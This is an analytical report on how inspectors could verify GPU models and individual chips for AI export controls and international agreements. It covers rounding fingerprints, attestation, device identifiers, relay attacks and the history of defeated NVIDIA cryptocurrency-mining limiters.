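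One of the tests adds 1, −1 and a very small number. The 1 and −1 cancel, and the small number remains only if the circuit kept enough digits. On the A100's generation, 2⁻²⁴ remained and 2⁻²⁵ disappeared. The H100 keeps an extra digit, so 2⁻²⁵ should remain, and one small multiplication might be enough to identify an A100 labelled as an H100.

Software also affects the result. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), NVIDIA's math library contains many programs for the same matrix multiplication and picks one based on the chip and the shape of the matrices. These programs can add numbers in different orders. One chip usually gives the same answer every time, but different architectures may use different programs.

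Badash and colleagues give an example in which an A100 returns 0.0020 and an L40S, from the later Ada Lovelace generation, returns 0. But they found that Ada chips use the same structure as the A100 to add numbers, so something else may explain the difference. An inspector can avoid this confusion by giving instructions directly to the tensor cores, as Badash and colleagues did in their tests, instead of using a library.

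In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) tried to identify GPUs from the output of AI models running on them. The work was meant to help customers who pay for a service on H100s but cannot inspect the hardware. The main method uses logits, the raw scores a language model gives each possible next word. The researchers split each score into its sign, exponent and fraction, then trained a standard classifier to recognise the patterns that different GPUs and software leave in these numbers.

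In most of the tests, the researchers knew which AI model was running and could run it themselves on every candidate GPU. Under those conditions, the classifier told an A100 from an RTX A6000, a workstation card, without error. In a harder test with 18 combinations of GPU, number format and software, it picked the right combination 83.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. It was always right for combinations that used one of the two number formats, but only 64 to 74 percent of the time for those that used the other. In some of those errors, the classifier may have confused two pieces of software on the same GPU, which wouldn't matter to an inspector.

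*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* also reports a test closer to a commercial service, with L40 and A40 GPUs in 16 combinations, in which accuracy was 99.1 percent. Another test included H100s and averaged 97.3 percent. But that test ran the AI model on groups of different sizes (four H100s, two AMD chips, and eight L40s or A40s), and the software split the model among the chips in different ways. The classifier may have recognised how the model was split instead of the type of chip.

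The method failed to distinguish the RTX 8000 from the RTX 2080 Ti, two cards of the same generation with almost the same number of tensor cores. It may also fail to identify export variants, because the Hopper models apparently share a die design. They should all round the same way unless NVIDIA changed the tensor cores or the library picks different programs. Zhang and colleagues didn't test an H800, H20 or H200.

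Results were much worse when the AI model was unknown. Those tests tried to identify only number formats, not GPUs, and accuracy on unfamiliar language models ranged from 22.7 to 60.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. An inspector with access to the card can avoid this problem by choosing the program and running it with identical software on the card and the reference sample. The number of requests processed together must also match, because it changed the logits too.

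Monfared and colleagues build a rounding fingerprint into their memory probe. The GPU runs a fixed set of calculations, turns the pattern of rounding errors into a key, and uses the key to scramble the stored data. A different GPU model should then produce a different key and the wrong answer. They write that such deviations "uniquely characterize a GPU *model*", but the RTX 8000 and 2080 Ti are a counterexample. They also caution that the fingerprint is "not a secure binding", and they give no error rate for it.

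These fingerprints can also be forged. Badash and colleagues used their findings to build a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. Its results matched those of the real tensor cores bit for bit in 100,000 small random multiplications. An operator with no H100s could use such a simulator to produce the answers an H100 would give.

Simulating the H100's rounding is slow, however. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows this way took the simulator 47 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. An H100 could do it in as little as 0.14 ms, more than 300,000 times faster. A rounding fingerprint is therefore much stronger with a deadline, because the chip has to round like an H100 at close to an H100's speed. Badash and colleagues mention that a simulator could run on a GPU, which would narrow the gap, but probably not enough for an A100 to keep up with an H100.

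Combining the two tests is less secure when someone passes off a faster chip as a slower one. An H100 slowed to an A100's speed could pass a speed test, but it still rounds like an H100, so the fingerprint could reveal it. However, the H100 could use its spare speed to imitate the A100's rounding. None of these studies tested whether it has enough spare speed to do this.

### Recognising one particular GPU

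A model fingerprint should be the same for every H100, unlike an individual fingerprint, which should differ between any two of them. Researchers have begun to measure individual fingerprints on accelerators using only software.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes a test that runs in rounds. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on every compute unit of a GPU tries to read and increase a shared counter, and the program records the order in which the threads reach it. Because of small manufacturing differences, some units tend to reach the counter sooner than others. The inspector supplies a random number, called a seed, which determines which threads take part and how long each one waits, so an operator can't replay an old answer when the seed is new.

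The experiment used 24 rented H200s. The program ran ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. Eight of every ten runs served as registered fingerprints, and the other two were tests. The registered fingerprint closest to a test run belonged to the right GPU in 98.8 percent of cases. Using the better match from two test runs raised accuracy to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval starting at 98.5 percent.

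These results are impressive for 24 chips of the same model, but every GPU in the test was already on the register, so the program only had to pick the nearest of 24 candidates. An inspector looking for swapped chips has to detect a GPU that isn't on the register. That requires a cut-off for how close a match must be, but Tee and Happel report that runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot. A site with 10,000 GPUs would also contain many more near matches. Tee and Happel haven't yet tested whether fingerprints survive transport, power cycling or temperature changes, all of which could easily occur between inspections.

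In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026), Alpay and Alpay measured how many clock cycles each compute unit needs to reach different parts of the memory on five rented GPUs, each a different model. They collect the measurements into a "certificate" that someone can check later without a GPU.

Some of these measurements differ between models. On a V100, from 2017, the memory looked the same from all 80 units. An H200 had two groups of 66 units, and access to the other group's half of the memory took 31 cycles longer. A B200 had two groups of 74, which fits its two dies, and the extra delay was 30 cycles. Lowering the clock should leave this pattern in place, so the test might expose a B200 that someone has slowed to pass as a Hopper chip. It probably couldn't tell an H100 SXM from an H200, because they have the same die design and number of units. The study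 tested only one card of each model, so we can't tell from it how much the pattern varies among genuine chips.

The evidence for individual fingerprints is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The pattern stayed very stable on an RTX 5090 during six hours of heavy use, with a typical variation of 0.09 cycles. The software also separated this card from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100 percent accuracy, but the two are different products with 170 and 188 compute units, so counting the units would also separate them. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research by others for the claim that two cards of the same model differ.

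Even a perfect fingerprint of an individual chip wouldn't prove which model it is, and neither would a photograph of its package's surface. If the operator presented an H800 as an H100 at registration, the fingerprint would match at every later visit and the chip would stay recorded as an H100.

If the inspector has already identified the card models by other means, checking for swapped cards on a later visit would take only a few seconds per card. Individual fingerprints could also catch an operator who shows the same genuine H100 in two racks, which a benchmark would miss because the card would pass both times.

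### Could another machine be doing the work?

All of these tests work only if the card in the rack does the computation itself. An operator could send the work to a few genuine H100s in another room, even if the rack held weaker cards or none at all. The inspector would still receive correct results on time, with the rounding errors expected from an H100.

Fresh random challenges stop the operator from storing answers in advance, but the operator can still forward a challenge to another machine. A deadline helps only if the round trip to that machine takes longer than the spare time the test allows. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a genuine H100 takes 12 ms and the deadline is 30 ms, the remaining 18 ms are enough for a round trip to a machine 1,800 kilometers away. The challenge can be as small as a seed for generating the matrices, and the answer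 as small as a digest, so their size adds almost no time to the trip.

Ivanov and colleagues propose setting the test's margin below the network delay. Their threshold was about 2.3 ms above the average, which corresponds to the delay from a helper more than 200 kilometers away. A helper in the next rack adds far less than a millisecond, which the test could not distinguish from normal variation.

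One proposed method for testing several GPUs in one server is to start with the most powerful and keep each one under control while testing the next. An inspector could extend this to a whole site by challenging every declared GPU at the same time. The operator would then need a hidden H100 for nearly every falsely declared GPU, instead of using one to respond for a hundred cards in turn. This would make cheating much more expensive, but it wouldn't help against an operator who is trying to hide a large number of H100s anyway.

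Monfared and colleagues design their probes to be hard to pass on to other kinds of hardware, and they accept that an identical GPU could do the work instead. That exception is reasonable for their purpose but not for an inspector who wants to know what is in a particular slot.

The most convincing answer is to isolate the card physically. The inspector brings a server with its own operating system, driver and clock, and installs the card in it with no other GPU and no network connection, so only the card can do the work. A power meter on the card's supply gives a further check.

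This is easy with a PCIe card. An SXM module sits on a large board with matching cooling, so the inspector would need a compatible server or would have to take over the operator's. An inspector using the operator's server could start it from a trusted drive, disconnect every network cable, and either remove the other GPUs or keep them busy with separate challenges. Somebody would still have to check the rest of the machine for hidden hardware, because it belongs to the operator.

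Isolating a card in the inspector's server makes a fast benchmark result trustworthy, but a slow result could still come from a faster chip that the card's firmware is throttling.

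## Device identifiers and signed attestation

Slowing a chip down doesn't necessarily change its identifiers. An H200 limited to an H20's speed may still report an H200's device code, firmware version and serial number. An operator can easily fake some of these. Attestation, a statement of the chip's identity and firmware signed with a key held inside the chip, is the hardest to fake.

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

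| Evidence | What it takes to fake | Can it separate an H800 from an H100? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | A new sticker | Only with NVIDIA's records |
| Model name from the driver | Control of the server's software | Yes |
| Device code | Control of the server's software, or altered hardware | Yes |
| Firmware version | Control of the server's software | Probably |
| Serial number or ID stored in the hardware | Control of the server's software | Only with NVIDIA's records |
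| Signed attestation | Access to a genuine chip or its key | Perhaps, but not from the standard result |

### What a card reports without a signature

Anyone can copy a printed serial number, so it is more useful when compared with the one stored electronically. NVIDIA's driver includes nvidia-smi, a tool that displays the stored serial number of a data-center card. If it differs from the printed one, someone has probably moved the label or replaced the board. The tool also displays a unique ID that doesn't appear on any label, so copying stickers won't reproduce it.

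The same tool shows the model name, but the operator's administrators control the driver and could replace nvidia-smi with a few lines of code that print "H100". Alpay and Alpay argue that a cloud company should have to reproduce the memory layout of the model it bills for, not just its name.

Every card sends the computer a number called the device code at start-up under PCI, the standard for expansion slots. Public databases list 2330 for the H100 SXM, 2331 for the H100 PCIe, 2322 for the H800 PCIe and 2329 for the H20, so the code distinguishes models that share a die. An inspector can read it without NVIDIA's driver.

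The code can be faked, though. In 2013, hobbyists changed the codes of some gaming cards by replacing resistors on the circuit board, and the driver then identified the cards as professional models. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have published how it sets the code on an H100. If it uses fuses, changing the code would be much harder. An operator could also run the inspector's software inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and feed it any code.

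Firmware is better protected on recent GPUs than on the old gaming cards that sellers disguised by editing it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes secure boot, a start-up check that lets the GPU run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Edited firmware should therefore fail to load. But NVIDIA signs the firmware of all its models, and the white paper doesn't explain whether secure boot would stop an H800 from running an H100's firmware.

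### How attestation works

Attestation relies on pairs of keys. A chip signs a message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement of who or what a public key belongs to. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture and issues a certificate for the matching public key.

NVIDIA leaves many of the details undocumented. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced them together from patents, open-source parts of the driver, and experiments on an H100. In outline, the process has four steps:

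1. The verifier, meaning the inspector's software, generates a fresh random number. This stops the operator from replaying an old answer.
2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. Each vouches for the next, starting from NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, since a tampered driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
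3. The GPU signs a report that contains the random number, the driver and firmware versions, and 64 records for measurements. A measurement is a short digest of a piece of firmware or a setting, and it changes if the firmware or setting does.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the measurements.

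The GPU signs the report with a second key, which it derives from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware and certifies with the fused key. Different firmware should therefore produce a different signing key.

The inspector receives a list of results, which in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes the hardware model, a unique ID, the firmware and driver versions, the status of the certificates, and whether secure boot and debugging are on.

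A failed comparison doesn't prove fraud. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that some genuine Hopper GPUs fail attestation after a repair that uses fuses to permanently switch off a faulty memory channel. The repair changes the measurements, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 don't accept the new values. An inspector should update the driver and repeat the attestation before alleging fraud.

### Which GPUs support it, and whether it names the model

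Attestation is part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect a customer's data from the owner of the server that processes it. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with Hopper and continued it with Blackwell. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, attestation works the same way on both. Intel (2026) offers a service for checking GPUs and has validated it on the H100 and B200. Its software also lists the H200 and B100.

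The A100 and A800 are one generation too old for signed attestation. Their generation, Ampere, does appear in one compatibility check in NVIDIA's list of claims, but an inspector shouldn't count on an A100 being able to attest.

The standard result probably doesn't show whether a GPU is an H100 or an H800. NVIDIA defines the model entry only as "GPU Hardware Model", and in Intel's sample result for Blackwell GPUs the value is GB100, which is the name of a chip design rather than a product. If Hopper works the same way, the H100, H800, H20 and H200 would all report GH100. One of the five certificates is called the model certificate, but "model" probably means the chip design there too.

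The signed report seems to contain more than the standard result shows. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* explains how to download the lists of expected values. The example list for the driver has GH100 in its name, so it apparently covers every model with that design. The name of the example list for the firmware has three numbers, 1010_0200_882, before the version number. NVIDIA's published verifier software takes these numbers from the signed report and labels them as the board project, board variant and chip variant. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* also has a column for the variant, next to the GPU's description and form factor.

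These numbers would very likely separate an SXM module from a PCIe card, and they may separate an H800 from an H100. NVIDIA doesn't seem to have stated publicly whether they do. An inspectorate with one reference sample of each model could easily test this by attesting both and comparing the numbers.

The measurements might also help. The memory repair shows that at least one of them depends on fuse settings, so the fuses that turn a GH100 into an H800 might affect a measurement too. But NVIDIA's lists name the entries only "Measurement_0", "Measurement_1" and so on, and they can allow several values for one entry. A pass could therefore mean only that the chip matches one of the permitted configurations, so the inspector would have to look at the raw values.

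NVIDIA could determine a chip's model by looking up the chip's unique ID in its production records, which presumably show the model it sold each chip as.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid report proves that the response to a fresh challenge was signed with a key NVIDIA issued to a genuine GPU, and that NVIDIA recognises the firmware measurements. It doesn't prove that the key is inside the card the inspector is holding. The operator's server carries the messages and could relay the challenge to a real H100 in another building. NVIDIA didn't design the protocol to prevent this, and Intel's guide says the server with the GPU can be "local or remote".

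As with benchmarks, the solution is to isolate the card in the inspector's own server. The verifier can send the challenge from that server, save the signed report, and check revocations and expected values later on another computer.

Attestation also makes a benchmark more trustworthy. In confidential-computing mode, the driver and the GPU agree on secret keys and encrypt the data they exchange. If the inspector controls the driver, benchmark results sent over that connection should come from the GPU that holds the keys. The inspector can then attribute the measured speed to a certified chip, but still doesn't know which slot the chip is in. Encryption slows data transfers, so the inspector should test the reference sample in the same mode.

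Unique IDs make it harder for an operator to use a few genuine chips to pass checks on behalf of many false ones. An inspector using benchmarks has to challenge every GPU at once to prevent this, but one using attestation can check a site over several days, because a reused chip's ID would appear twice. An operator with two sites could still move chips between them undetected unless the inspectors compare their ID lists.

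Attestation reveals nothing about a chip that doesn't produce a report. An operator who declares an H100 as an A100 can leave confidential computing off, and an inspector wouldn't expect an A100 to attest anyway. Passing off an H200 as an H20 is harder if the H20 supports attestation, because a missing report would be suspicious and the chip's variant code might identify it as an H200.

Researchers with physical access to servers have compromised confidential-computing protections on some processors, including attestation keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for NVIDIA, list "basic physical attacks" among the threats its design covers and "sophisticated physical attacks" among those it doesn't. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access could extract the keys, and propose individual fingerprints as a substitute. There seems to be no public report of anyone extracting a key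 from an NVIDIA GPU.

NVIDIA's limits make sense for a bank that rents a GPU and worries about the cloud company snooping. They are less reassuring in an inspection, where the suspected cheat owns the chips and may have years to work on them. Still, each stolen key provides only one ID, so an operator who wanted to fake 10,000 H100s would need 10,000 different keys, and NVIDIA could revoke the certificate of any key it knew had leaked.

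### NVIDIA's inventory software

NVIDIA already gathers some of this evidence through Fleet Intelligence, a service that monitors customers' GPUs. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported in May that the service was free and generally available for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. A small program that the operator installs on each server sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. According to NVIDIA's launch post, the service combines an inventory, health checks and attestation. When NVIDIA first announced the software, it was optional, and the company emphasised that the software could read GPU data but not change GPU settings.

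NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service had been optional, but on November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses its readings and the delay in a server's replies to judge whether the chips are where they should be.

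A rule like this might have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, because a replica can't run the program. The real servers in China could have run it, but their replies would have taken longer than replies from the country where they were supposed to be. A short delay is good evidence that a chip is near a given place. Alpay and Alpay used 168 measuring points on the internet to put a rented B200 within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center. A long delay is weaker evidence that a chip is far away, since a slow network or a deliberate pause has the same effect.

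The service may not attest Hopper chips, such as the H100s in the inspector's rack. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* states that the service attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. This needs confirmation from NVIDIA, because Saturn Cloud is a vendor and NVIDIA's separate attestation software does support Hopper. If it is right, an H100 appears in the inventory only through unsigned readings, which the operator's software could fake. TechInformed, retelling a Reuters report, wrote that NVIDIA planned to offer location checks on Blackwell first because of its stronger attestation.

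The requirement also reaches only companies that deal openly with NVIDIA. A smuggler has no reason to install the program.

### When one side doesn't trust NVIDIA

All of these signatures depend on NVIDIA, which holds the key behind the root certificate, publishes the expected values and decides which certificates to revoke. Intel's service can check a GPU's report with a local verifier instead of sending it to NVIDIA, but the verifier still needs NVIDIA's expected values and certificate checks.

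An American export inspector can probably accept that, although NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the outcome. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

False certificates from the manufacturer would be a much bigger problem under an agreement between the United States and China. Suppose Chinese inspectors visit an American data center whose computing power is capped. Under pressure from the US government, NVIDIA could give H200s the certificates of a weaker model. The signatures would be valid, so the inspectors could not detect the lie from the certificates alone.

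Distrust also affects inspections in China. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, including ones for tracking and remote shutdown. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors. Chinese officials who distrust the hardware are unlikely to welcome a program that reports to the manufacturer.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research organisation RAND, treats untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for security features built into chips. It also describes sources of evidence that don't rely on those features. Separate devices could record data travelling between chips or measure the chips' power use. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could provide further checks.

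The monitoring devices need chips of their own, and those chips also have to be trusted. One solution is for each side to bring its own device. A passive splitter sends the same light from an optical cable to both devices, and the two sides compare what they recorded. Both sides then have to inspect only the splitter, which contains no processor.

These proposals are mostly meant to establish what a data center computes rather than which chips it contains. They could still catch a chip declared as a weaker model, because monitoring continues after the inspector has left. If 1,000 supposed H20s complete more training in a week than 1,000 H20s could, the declaration is false, whatever certificates the chips hold. An H200 that stays throttled would go undetected, but its owner would gain little from its extra speed until someone removed the limit.

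Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until research and infrastructure advance substantially. They list comparing a scanned chip layout with its design files as one of the open problems. Such a comparison would let a state check a chip's circuits without relying on the manufacturer's claims.

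## Cryptocurrency hash-rate limiters and how they failed

The best public evidence on how hard it is to remove a throttled chip's limiter comes from gaming cards. In February 2021, NVIDIA began selling graphics cards that slowed down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Fifteen months later, miners could run most of the affected models at full speed and the rest at about 90 percent.

### Why NVIDIA slowed its own cards

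Ethereum used to pay people called miners to help maintain its shared ledger. A miner's computer combined a trial number with data from the ledger, checked whether the result fell below a threshold, and tried another number if it didn't. The hash rate is the number of attempts per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). Each attempt read 64 times from a dataset of about 4 gigabytes, so a card's memory speed largely determined its hash rate (Xing, 2025, *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*).

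Gaming cards have fast memory, and miners bought so many of the cards that gamers struggled to find any. An RTX 3060, a mid-range card, could earn a miner about $5 a day in profit (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*).

A week before the RTX 3060 went on sale, NVIDIA announced that the card's driver would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Miners could instead buy a new line of cards called CMP (Cryptocurrency Mining Processor), which had no display outputs.

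The fastest CMP model then announced mined more slowly than an unlimited RTX 3080, a gaming card, and used more power. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* lists the CMP model at 86 MH/s and 320 watts. The RTX 3080 reached 98 MH/s at 224 watts. Miners therefore had good reason to keep buying gaming cards and to attack the limiter.

NVIDIA published few details of how the limiter worked. Ethereum mining is easy to tell apart from games and most other programs because it consists almost entirely of random memory reads. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* quotes the company as saying there was a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. The card was supposed to reject an altered driver or altered firmware.

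### How miners got the speed back

NVIDIA was the first to defeat the limiter, and did so by accident. In March 2021 it gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the throttling code. Smith explains that the card accepted this driver because NVIDIA had signed it. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and it had no expiry date, so miners could keep using it. It didn't help every miner, because it was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the other checks for mining still worked.

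In May 2021 NVIDIA began shipping revised RTX 3060s and extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) reports that the firmware on these cards did not work with older drivers that lacked the throttle. NVIDIA labeled the boxes of the three newly limited models "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. Cards already sold kept their full speed, so one RTX 3080 could mine twice as fast as another. An inspector using an older card as a reference could have mistaken a newer one for a fake.

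The dies were easier to tell apart. Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA announces 'Lite Hash Rate' anti-mining refresh* (2021) reports new chip numbers for the limited cards, such as GA102-202 for the RTX 3080. These numbers show that a card left the factory with a limiter, but not whether the limiter still works.

In August 2021, a new version of NBMiner became the first mining software to partly restore a limited card's hash rate, reaching up to 70 percent of the full rate. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* (2021) reports one user's result. Miners could also use a card's full capacity by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time.

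In May 2022 the mining software company NiceHash released a version of its software that recovered the full hash rate on most limited cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* and PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported tests on an RTX 3080 Ti that supported this. Tom's Hardware found that the newest version of the limiter, on the 12 GB RTX 3080, still worked. Later that month NiceHash announced that it could recover 90 percent of the full rate on that card (Tom's Hardware, *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*, 2022).

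Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022. About a month later, NVIDIA released driver 522.25 without the limiter and, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), didn't mention the change in the release notes. PC Gamer confirmed the removal by mining Ethereum Classic, an offshoot that still used almost the same calculation (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

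The table gives the published rates. The first row comes from Notebookcheck.

| Date | Card | What changed | Before (MH/s) | After (MH/s) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | RTX 3060 | NVIDIA's developer driver | 25 | 45–50 | Notebookcheck |
| August 2021 | RTX 3060 Ti | Mining software, partial recovery | 30 | 40.5 | Tom's Hardware |
| May 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | Mining software, full recovery | 77 | 108–110 | Tom's Hardware |
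| May 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | Mining software, full recovery | 85–88 | 117 | PC Gamer |
| Later in May 2022 | RTX 3080 12GB | Mining software, 90 percent recovery | 65 | about 104 (NiceHash's figure) | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | NVIDIA's driver without the limiter | 75 | 103 | PC Gamer |

The two "before" figures for the RTX 3080 Ti in May 2022 are well over half of its full rate. They probably include the partial recovery from 2021, since a leaked test from the card's launch gave only 58 MH/s. Memory settings and cooling also differed between testers, so the rows aren't exactly comparable.

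### Driver, firmware, fuses and missing parts

NVIDIA could switch off the Ethereum limiter with a new driver because the limiter depended on software that NVIDIA could change. Limits in the driver are the easiest to remove, followed by those in signed firmware, those set by fuses, and those that result from missing parts.

A driver runs on the owner's computer, so the owner can replace it. NVIDIA's driver for the RTX 4090 blocked direct transfers between cards, which are useful when several GPUs work on one AI model, even though the hardware supported them. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that the startup Tiny Corp released its own driver in June 2024 that enabled these transfers.

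Signed firmware is harder to change. According to TechPowerUp, owners could run modified firmware on gaming cards up to the RTX 20 series. On newer cards, they could still load unmodified firmware from a different version of the same card, such as one with a higher power limit. This doesn't show that an H800 would accept an H100's firmware, because data-center chips may have stricter checks.

Fuses are permanent, but users can sometimes work around the restriction they impose. The CMP 170HX, a mining card from 2021, has the same GA100 die as the A100, but with 70 active compute units instead of 108 and only 8 GB of memory. NVIDIA also slowed down one common type of instruction, apparently to make the card useless for anything but mining. *All GB/s without FLOPS*, by the blogger niconiconi, reports 0.39 TFLOPS on a standard 32-bit benchmark and 6.25 on a version that avoided that instruction.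 After a similar change, a fluid simulation went from about 27 percent of an A100's speed to 90 percent.

Xing later tested the same model and also found that its 32-bit speed rose more than 15-fold when programs avoided the instruction that the limiter slowed. Some language-model tests ran more than three times as fast. Neither Xing nor niconiconi removed the limiter or restored the card's 38 inactive compute units and missing memory. niconiconi couldn't tell whether NVIDIA had used fuses or firmware for some of the card's restrictions.

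Software cannot restore missing hardware. The RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card for China, has 12 memory chips instead of 16 and four disabled memory channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*. A skilled technician can sometimes solder missing parts onto a circuit board, but adding a memory stack inside an H100's package would be much harder, and probably impossible without a packaging plant.

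Future chips could have a throttle built into the silicon to slow AI work while leaving other programs mostly unaffected. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) reports simulation tests of one such throttle.

### Has anyone restored an export variant?

In one documented case, overclocking made up for disabled compute units, at least for graphics. The RTX 4090D, NVIDIA's slower RTX 4090 for China, has 114 active compute units instead of 128. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's sanctions-compliant 4090D gaming GPU for China is overclockable* describes how HKEPC, a Hong Kong review site, raised one card's clock speed by 200 megahertz. Its score in a graphics test rose by 9.3 percent, to about the level of a standard RTX 4090. The card drew up to 558 watts, above its normal limit of 425.

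The 14 missing units stayed off, and the other 114 ran faster. HKEPC didn't test AI work, but if matrix speed rises in proportion to the clock, adding 200 megahertz to the rated 2,520 would raise the card's TPP from 4,707 to about 5,080. NVIDIA had designed the card to stay under the limit of 4,800. A limit on the number of units therefore doesn't cap performance unless something also caps the clock.

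NVIDIA took a different approach with the next model, the RTX 5090D. It has all the compute units of the RTX 5090 and the same clock speeds, but its rated AI performance is 29 percent lower. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays a forum user's unconfirmed claim, made before the card was on sale, that it locks itself after three seconds of certain AI or mining work. Jon Peddie Research's *Second best not good enough says China* reports that NVIDIA locked the V2 version's AI speed in firmware.

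The forum user also thought that nobody could change the RTX 5090D's power limit. Khan later reported in *ASUS Unofficial XOC BIOS With 2001W Power Limit Is Now Available* that unofficial firmware raised it to 2,001 watts. There seems to be no public report that this firmware, or anything else, has restored the card's AI speed.

The A800 and H800 matter more to an inspector. When NVIDIA launched the A800, it said that the chip met the US government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to Euronews (2022). In *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*, HotHardware guessed that the A800 had a lock like the one on the mining-limited cards, but offered no evidence. The A100 has 12 NVLink connections of 50 GB/s each, so NVIDIA may have limited the A800 to 400 GB/s by switching off four of them with fuses, firmware or both.

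There seems to be no English-language report of anyone restoring the link speed of an A800 or H800. This is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because most of these chips went to China, and a successful attempt would more likely be reported in Chinese, if anyone published it at all.

### Two problems for an inspector

The first problem is that a chip's speed can change while its identity stays the same. An RTX 3060 that ran NVIDIA's faulty driver had the same die, markings and signed firmware as before, and the driver's signature was valid too. If the same thing happened to an H20, a signed attestation could correctly identify the chip as an H20 even though it ran much faster than its data sheet specifies. The attestation report would still contain the driver and firmware versions, so an inspector could check for versions known to lift a limit.

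So an inspector who finds a genuine export variant shouldn't assume that its speed is fixed. If NVIDIA confirms that fuses impose the limit, one careful test of that chip model may be enough, but if the limit is in firmware, the inspector needs to repeat the test at later visits. An agreement that caps total computing power might instead count each firmware-limited chip at its full speed from the start.

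The second problem is that a limiter can make a card's measured speed depend on the test's workload and length. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021) reports that the original RTX 3060 began mining at 40 MH/s and then slowed down, while the revised card ran at 21 MH/s from the start, with no loss of speed in games. A very short mining benchmark would have measured nearly twice the speed the original card could sustain. A gaming benchmark would not have detected the limiter on either card.

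The CMP 170HX, by contrast, can seem weaker than it is. In the standard benchmark it was slower than a modern CPU, although its memory is nearly as fast as an A100's. A power meter wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the card also drew little power, less than 75 of its 250 watts in most stress tests. niconiconi at first suspected a hardware fault.

AI programs vary far more than Ethereum mining does, but an inspectorate's published benchmark is just as easy to recognise as mining. An operator who controls the driver could slow an H200 to an H20's speed whenever that benchmark runs, and let it work normally otherwise. The inspector can make this harder by using an independently obtained driver, adding real AI programs that the operator hasn't seen, and running some of them for several minutes.

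### How far gaming cards predict data-center chips

The miners had several advantages. Many owned a suitable card and could see within seconds whether an attempt had worked. NiceHash had a commercial reason to fund the work, and once its program worked on one card, it could be copied to all the others at almost no cost. Few people can afford to experiment on an H100 in the same way.

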